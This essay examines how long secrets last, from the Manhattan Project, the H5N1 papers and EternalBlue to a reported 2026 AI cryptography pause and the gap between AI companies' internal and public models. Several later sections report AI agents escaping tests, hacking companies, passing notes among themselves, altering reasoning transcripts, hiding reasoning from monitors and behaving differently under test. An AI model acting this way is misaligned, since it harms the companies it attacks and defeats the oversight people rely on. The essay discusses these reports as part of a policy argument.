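Secrecy can protect people from dangerous knowledge only while the secret lasts, and how long it lasts can vary greatly. In 1933, while living in Britain, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He told few people and transferred his patent application to the British navy to keep it secret. According to Ord, only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, thought of it in the next six years.

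In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei can split, and he published almost at once. Within about a week of hearing the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had all thought of a chain reaction. Leo Szilard had planned to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. He eventually persuaded Fermi, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, in March and April 1939. The team's second article showed that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later.

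### The graphite measurements

Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many, and Fermi had found that pure graphite worked. Szilard persuaded him not to publish this. Szilard also stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb.

British and German physicists also measured graphite, and both wrongly rejected it, perhaps because their samples were impure. The Americans later told the British about the mistake. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. If Fermi had published his graphite results, the Germans would have had a reason to measure again. Kantrowitz complained that secrecy keeps a project from correcting its own errors, but in this case it may have kept the Germans from correcting theirs.

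Historians dispute how much the withheld result mattered. Ord writes that the Germans never discovered their error. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, argues that the physicist Wilhelm Hanle did trace it to impurities and told the army, which decided that purer graphite would cost too much. If so, the army would have learned little from Fermi's paper. Soviet physicists had already published the correct answer in 1940 in the *Physical Review*, an American journal, but apparently nobody in Germany noticed.

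Other secrets from the same period lasted for very different lengths of time. German physicists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, two months after the Americans. But Szilard thought of the best layout for a reactor, with lumps of uranium spaced evenly through the graphite or heavy water, in July 1939, and the Germans first tried it in February 1945. It would have been hard to predict which idea would stay secret longer.

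### What Soviet spies took

In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret report on the atomic bomb, so Soviet intelligence had it at about the same time as American scientists. In March 1943 spies revealed that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb, neither of which Soviet physicists had realised.

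The spies eventually supplied about 10,000 pages, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them separately provided the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test in 1949. The second spy's version was useful because Soviet officials worried that the first might be American disinformation, and they had reason to expect that they would be executed if the test failed.

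Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. But Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, guessed in a reply to a reader of his blog that the Soviet bomb would have arrived at about the same time without spying (*Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, 2013). He thinks that getting some kind of bomb depends mostly on spending enough, and that the main obstacle was a shortage of good uranium ore. The head of the Soviet programme said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year, which is close to the low end of that estimate for all the spying.

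Britain's experience supports Wellerstein. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb, but Britain did not test one until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. But information from spies about plutonium helped the Soviet Union get around its shortage of ore, because making plutonium made better use of its low-grade uranium than separating uranium-235 would have.

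Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than most of Congress did. Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee investigating wartime spending, received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945, more than three years after Cairncross sent his summary. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage. Compartmentalisation did little to stop Klaus Fuchs, because his job as a physicist gave him access to much of what he stole. Ted Hall, who volunteered to spy at 19, told the Soviets that he did not want their country to face blackmail at a peace conference, so one of his reasons for spying was the American monopoly that secrecy was meant to protect.

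The same precautions worked better against Germany. Captured German physicists seemed surprised when they heard about Hiroshima, and some suspected propaganda. Wellerstein attributes much of this success to luck, because the project was so large that anyone who thought to look could have inferred it from the gap in published research, as a group of Indian physicists did.

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project that left out key details. The first version accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

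### The bird flu papers

In biology, the best-known attempt to withhold a result concerned the two H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011, one from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Fouchier had already described his findings in a conference talk, so only the details were still secret.

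Public health officials and some researchers would still have needed those details, and no system existed for sharing the details only with them. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and prevent any recipient from leaking the details. In February 2012, participants at a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that partial publication was impractical and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

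The American board reversed itself at the end of March, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The majority said the revised papers did not appear to give information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for them in wild viruses. Fouchier had also clarified that his virus was less deadly to the test animals than many people had assumed. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

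Both papers were in print by June, so the request delayed publication of the details by about six months. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused this kind of experiment, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year. The delay gave the US government time to write a policy for reviewing such research before it began. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers, but that does not show the board was right to change its mind, because misuse that is unlikely in any one year could still happen later.

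### Secret ciphers and open ones

Cryptographers have long been wary of secret designs. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not have to be secret and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now take this to mean that a cipher should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

If a key leaks, its owner can choose another in seconds, but replacing a leaked design may mean replacing every device that uses it. Others can also discover a weakness in the design for themselves, which makes it an objective secret in Quist's terms, whereas a key is a subjective one.

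TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s used by police forces and power companies, did not follow this principle. Its encryption algorithms were secret until researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio and published their findings in 2023. One algorithm, TEA1, had an 80-bit key, which should have meant about 1.2 trillion trillion possibilities for an attacker to try. A step inside the algorithm cut the key to 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can search in minutes. The organisation behind the standard replied that export rules had determined the strength of the encryption. The designers may therefore have known about the weakness from the start, but their customers did not learn of it for more than 25 years.

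HAWK is an example of the open approach. It was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, and its designers had published it so that others could attack it. Experts examined it for two years. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, before anyone depended on it.

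Halving the length of an encryption key cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. A computer that tries a trillion keys a second would need about seven months to try every 64-bit key and about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

Experts reviewed HAWK openly for two years, though, and missed a flaw that a model found in less than three days. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 are more worrying, because they are in encryption that people already use. According to Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the New York Times has identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. Mathematicians have studied that method in public since the 1980s. Publishing a design gives people a chance to find its flaws, but finding them may take decades.

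### EternalBlue

An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to the manufacturer or keep it for spying. The NSA found one in Microsoft Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. According to press reports, the agency used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft. It told the company only after learning that the tool had been stolen, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

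That May, criminal software called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue in an attack that the White House later estimated caused $10 billion in damage. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

Both attacks came after the patch, so disclosure did not protect people who had not installed it. But an earlier warning would have given them years instead of weeks to install it, and Microsoft would not have kept selling new versions of Windows with the flaw. The NSA gained intelligence by keeping the flaw secret, while the people who suffered much of the harm when it leaked had never known they were at risk. The leak also gave a working tool to attackers who could not have found the flaw themselves.

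### The cryptography pause of 2026

In late 2026 the US government reportedly tried to delay the discovery of flaws in encryption as well as their publication. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

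VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied, but a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say all three did, Anthropic from October and Google from November. Barrett reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) that the agency disputes this account. According to Grubbs, the NSA says its work with the companies is meant to protect them from foreign spies.

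In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had just argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Goldwasser is not against all secrecy. In her essay for *Fortune*, Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, since defenders may need time to respond. Her objection is to slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it.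 (She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the essay discloses.)

The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a result that does not exist yet. Ord guesses that secrets are even harder to keep in a commercial setting in peacetime than they were at Los Alamos, and if he is right, a discovery at an AI company might soon reach a rival government. But a pause keeps knowledge from a rival only while the rival depends on stealing it. One of Reuters' sources said a pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not.

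The proposed rules go further than a pause. Reuters reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a right to see significant findings first. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) warns that limiting researchers could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

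While Grubbs, a cryptographer, was writing his essay, Anthropic barred all customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company expects the ban to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, but admits it may block the design of new cryptography and some related mathematics. That percentage may understate the harm, because very few people design encryption and everyone else relies on their work. Grubbs fears that engineers will lose these tools just when they need them to design replacements.

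Officials could not keep the general danger secret and also get people to act on it. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, had argued publicly in September that AI might break public-key encryption, which protects messaging and web browsing. The government's warning in December gave rivals a further reason to look for a way to break it, much as Hiroshima had confirmed that an atomic bomb was possible. The warning also led Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption, which they could not have been expected to do without a reason.

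### How long a secret has to last

Secrecy has delayed rivals by years when they lacked an essential idea and were not looking in the right place, as with the German reactor designs. The delay is usually only months when several capable groups are working on the same problem, and there may be none if an insider is passing on the results. Whether a delay is useful depends on what people can do in that time.

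Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret software flaws each year. The true rate of rediscovery is probably higher, because a spy agency that finds the same flaw will not announce it. AI could also raise the rate greatly. The table shows the chance that a flaw is still secret after different periods, using RAND's figure and three hypothetical ones.

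| Chance of rediscovery each year | Still secret after six months | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 97% | 94% | 75% |
| 20% | 89% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 32% | 10% | Under 0.01% |

If a secret flaw has a 50% chance of becoming known each year, it will probably stay secret long enough for a fix that takes six months, but almost certainly not for one that takes five years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to replace their encryption within months, but organisations with older equipment may need much longer. Even a successful delay only partly protects encrypted messages, because eavesdroppers can record them now and read them once they can break the encryption.

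Some dangerous knowledge can't be made harmless by installing a fix. A method for making a pandemic virus would have to stay secret until the world had good defences against it, which could take decades. Even at RAND's low rate for software, such a secret would have a 50% chance of coming out within about 12 years.

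## What AI developers keep from outside view

Anthropic and OpenAI do not hide that they have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, hid its existence from most of Congress. The leading AI companies mainly keep secret how they trained such models, many test results, and much of the evidence about whether the models are safe.

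AI developers withhold different information from different people, and for different lengths of time. Companies keep their training methods from rivals as trade secrets, so they don't have to set a date for releasing them, unlike US officials, who must set one when they classify a document. Companies usually publish a model's test scores when they release the model. A few outside evaluators see more than the public does, on the condition that the company may redact parts of what they write. News of accidents comes out irregularly, and in one case in 2026 the victim was the first to report the attack.

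### Scores for transparency

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. They disclosed nothing about the data behind their models, the risks those models pose or what they were doing to address them.

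The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in the previous edition, according to a blog post, foxxelabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). Companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive, because the researchers had also made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies. Two of those four scored lowest, and without them the average would have been about 45. In the first edition, the best of ten companies scored only 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, so scores rose before they fell.

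The index in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) is of limited use for judging catastrophic risk because it grades released products, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. A company could score well and still tell the public nothing about the unreleased models its own researchers use. Participation is also voluntary. OpenAI, Google and five other companies submitted their own reports, while the graders compiled the reports on Anthropic, xAI and four others.

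### How far internal models are ahead

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided better data on one company. METR, an outside evaluator, had spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

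METR's chart plots the scores of Anthropic's models against time. It includes public models and internal snapshots that only Anthropic's staff could use. Several of the snapshots are named only "Model 2" or "Model 4". Each snapshot's date is the day when most employees could use it.

The scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Anthropic uses the same method as Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, but adds its own internal tests, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains.

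Equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples in the length of task that a model can complete, not to a fixed number of correct answers. A gain of five points therefore means a similar proportional improvement for a weak model and a strong one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user's notes on the chart, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, or one point about every 13 days. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so a point used to take about 24 days.

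Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared internal and public capabilities daily from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 points (4.5 to 5.4, depending on the assumptions). That is slightly less than the jump Anthropic made with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calculated to be 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend.

The table converts these gaps into time.

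| Gap | Points | At the recent pace | At the pace before October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two internal models that share a date with a public one | 1.6 to 1.7 | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Brinton's lowest average | 4.5 | 8 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Brinton's main average | 5 | 9 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Brinton's highest average | 5.4 | 10 weeks | 18 weeks |

Nine weeks is shorter than the low end of Kokotajlo's guess, but he counted from when a capability first existed to when it was announced. A small team may work with a new model for some time before most employees can use it, and the announcement can come long before the release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had been withholding Mythos from the public for four months when *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared. The chart covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's gap is longer.

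Some of the gap comes from caution. *Beware delaying public deployment* also lists two cases in which the US government held up a release, by putting export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and by restricting OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company can describe what a model does without releasing it, so an unreleased model is not necessarily secret.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen. As progress speeds up, the same delay hides more capability. On METR's figures, nine weeks was worth less than three points before October 2025 and is worth about five now. The delay itself may also grow, because releasing a model takes work that does nothing for a company's own research, such as building filters against misuse and teaching the model to design slides. A company cannot sell access to a model it keeps to itself, which is a strong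 reason to release, but Patel thinks that getting to superintelligence first would be worth more. (He and Brinton would both stop companies from using unreleased models to build better ones.)

Outsiders who see only the public models may also misjudge how fast AI is advancing. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that they could argue Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. dprkay is less certain, because a jump followed by a milder acceleration, to 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data points quite well.

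### What METR saw but could not publish

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. The chart was only part of its evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

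METR could not describe some of its evidence, but it was allowed to list the kinds, which include estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. In one passage that dprkay quotes, where an Anthropic researcher gives a favoured interpretation, the published text reads only "redacted non-AI factor". METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but readers need to know what the other factors were to check that guess.

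Selective secrecy is difficult here because the facts that would show how close Anthropic is to automating its research might also help a competitor automate its own, but Anthropic alone decided which facts carried that risk.

METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also said it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

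Partway through the study, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result would have been valuable because the argument that secrecy gives developers time for safety work depends on how a leading company uses that time.

### How much of the research AI now does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and outsiders cannot see the work those models rated.

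Figures for computer code are even more dramatic but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By the third quarter, the company was claiming an increase to more than 45 times the 2024 level in a securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The warning must apply even more strongly to this larger figure.

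Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the work while people still make most of the decisions that matter for the next model.

OpenAI has published some data. dprkay calculates from one of its graphs that a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use was consuming about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier.

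Companies have mixed incentives when they publish estimates of how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But in its public risk report in August, the company erred on the side of caution, claiming that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both versions may be accurate, but the public one did not reveal how close the estimate was to 2.

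### Models without their usual safeguards

Customers use models that have been safety-tested and that run with filters and monitoring. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned at a briefing in Washington on 29 September that developers' employees often use models without these protections. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Chan as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan added that the safety tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models.

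Chan thought missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but he did not name one. The day before, he and Manning had published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. That paper was about the future risk of AI speeding up its own development, so co-authoring it did not mean the companies' researchers endorsed what Chan and Manning said at the briefing.

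The companies' own accounts support part of the warning. In July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, and it later emerged that they had also breached a second company. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test, and its August report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions. Anthropic said Claude models had hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

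Evaluators have to turn off the safeguards that make a model refuse if they want to measure the most it can do. That does not justify turning off monitoring, which can alert staff to an escape without changing the test result.

OpenAI later paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after another escape in which a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, gives these dates, but *Fortune* reported the pause on 26 September, while it was under way. In August the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its training.

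Six days is quick compared with the 32 years Soviet authorities took to acknowledge the explosion at Kyshtym. But the public still depends on the company to report such events, and outsiders don't know how many have gone unreported.

### What employees say

Some of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from staff who talk to journalists. On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

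OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. Neither company denied the employees' account in the replies Mills quotes.

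The report is hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous. Mills does not say how many of them work at each company, and some who described the debate over training new models were outside both companies. Two dozen people cannot show what "many employees" believe at companies with thousands of staff, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. Readers also cannot tell which sources had used the models and which had only heard about them.

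The general worry has some support on the record, though the claims about particular models have none. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

Employees have reason to stay anonymous. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

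The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what information the researchers handled and what the rules allowed them to share. The dispute matters to evaluators either way, because employees who are unsure what they may disclose are likely to say less. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, relied on interviews with staff.

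## Whether the historical arguments hold for advanced AI

The nuclear and biological cases are a useful guide to AI only where the danger works in a similar way, and the similarity varies among the four routes to catastrophe.

### Accidents that nobody can calculate

In July 1945 a small group of scientists decided for everyone alive that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to make similar judgements about a powerful AI, and this part of the comparison seems sound.

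The physicists had one great advantage over AI developers, though, because they could use an established theory to calculate the danger. Kokotajlo contrasts AI with rocketry in an essay for the AI Futures Project. SpaceX simulates each Starship launch using established physics and decades of measurements, and Starships still kept exploding. AI developers have no laws of cognition that would let them predict which goals a training process will produce, and he adds that nobody can reliably measure those goals afterwards.

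Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers still have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests.

Outside reviewers need more access when no theory predicts how a system will behave. A physicist could have checked on paper the Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but someone reviewing an AI system has to run experiments on it. A developer that publishes its safety case but lets nobody test the model therefore gives reviewers much less than the Manhattan Project would have by releasing its calculation.

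An AI system might also hide its own flaws, which a reactor cannot do. Soviet engineers measured the flaw in the Chernobyl control rods with ordinary instruments, and the flaw stayed dangerous because of how people handled the result. Sam Manning of GovAI, quoted by Gioino, said the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. The agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand. Manning's colleague Alan Chan said the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

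The case shows that AI systems attempt concealment. Because investigators caught these agents, it can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

The argument that more reviewers will find more flaws is weaker if an AI model can detect when it is being tested. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a thousand reviewers who run the same kind of test will all miss the flaw. Reviewers who can study how the company trained the model or examine its inner workings have a better chance of finding it, but companies guard that material closely.

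Anyone can experiment with released AI models that are closely related to hidden ones, whereas nobody outside the Manhattan Project could experiment with a slightly weaker atomic bomb. A flaw in a released model could warn people about a hidden one, much as Soviet engineers discovered the control rod flaw partly by testing a reactor of the same type in Lithuania. This does not work for flaws that appear only above a certain level of ability. For example, tests on a model that is too weak to fool its monitors reveal little about whether its successor could.

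### Stolen weights and stolen blueprints

Soviet spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors before it could test one. Someone who steals an AI model's weights doesn't have to understand how the model works and needs only enough computers to run it, which many companies and governments already own.

A thief could immediately use a stolen model that can break into computer systems. To do harm with a model that can help design a pathogen, the thief would still need a laboratory and practical skill, so some of the old protection remains in biology.

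Rivals cannot rediscover a particular set of weights, because two developers who train equally capable models will end up with different weights. In Quist's terms, the weights are closer to a subjective secret, like an invasion date, while the methods for building the model are an objective secret. Good security can therefore protect the weights for as long as they are worth stealing, but hiding the methods only delays rivals.

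Unlike the bomb's builders, AI companies can also let the public use a model under supervision, then add filters or withdraw access if someone finds a dangerous use. That makes this kind of release easier to reverse than publishing a paper or model weights, although a user who has already obtained instructions for making a toxin can keep them.

### Whether rivals can race any harder

Kokotajlo favours openness partly because he thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what they learn. If he is right, disclosing capabilities does little harm.

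In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in September that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Anthropic wants to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this also drives a race towards superintelligence.

Anthropic may also have little spare computing power to put into a race. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dwarkesh Patel cites a leaked letter from an investment fund, Situational Awareness. The letter estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power already goes to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude. Even if Anthropic stopped serving customers, it could increase the computing power for these uses by at most 43%, and it would lose most of its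 revenue.

But a company can also race harder by taking less care, which causes the danger in the formal models of races. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents. Companies racing as hard as they could would not have done that, and a company that has slowed down could speed up again if it learned that a rival was ahead. Kokotajlo may therefore be right about how much money and effort companies are putting in, but wrong that they have no caution left to give up.

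### Fewer people who could refuse

A large secret project depends on many people, any of whom may refuse to continue or may tell an outsider about it. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, and more than two dozen people talked to Axios about unreleased models. Automated research could weaken this check, because a company could replace much of its research staff with copies of a model, record everything the copies do and erase their memories after each task.

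Suppose, using invented numbers, that each employee independently has a 2% chance of exposing a plot to seize power. With 300 employees, someone would almost certainly expose it, but the chance falls to about 45% with 30 employees and 18% with 10. Here the unilateralist's curse benefits the public, because one person is enough to reveal the plot. The real chances could be lower, because plotters would choose loyal people.

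AI workers might refuse too, but that depends on how the company trains them. Kokotajlo says a few people might decide in private whether their most powerful systems should always obey official instructions, or should alert the public or the government if the people in charge appear to have become corrupt. Anyone planning to abuse power would choose obedience, which is a good reason to make companies publish the goals they train their models to follow.

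Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AI project to involve the president. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

A large AI project is harder to hide because it needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, and because investors usually want to see products. But a data centre that serves customers looks much like one whose models are designing their successors, so outsiders could know about a data centre without knowing what it was being used for.

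According to Mills, some people would address the danger of advanced models by keeping them inside the top AI companies, which could give outsiders access through products for particular fields. This might reduce misuse, but it would give a few companies exclusive control of the most powerful technology. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. That criticism applies to this proposal, but not to Kokotajlo or Patel, who fear superintelligence and want more disclosure.

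### Waiting before a model builds its successor

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a legal limit on how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He thinks developers can build AI safely, but only if they slow down.

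Companies have used AI for years to do routine parts of their research, such as writing code that filters data. In the extreme case, a model would design its successor, which would design the next one, with no human involved or able to follow the process. Amodei thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it. He would therefore make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

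In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would total 12 weeks.

The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, estimates how much each rule would delay two milestones. He assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

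| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland supports the longer wait but thinks it should be longer still. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years.

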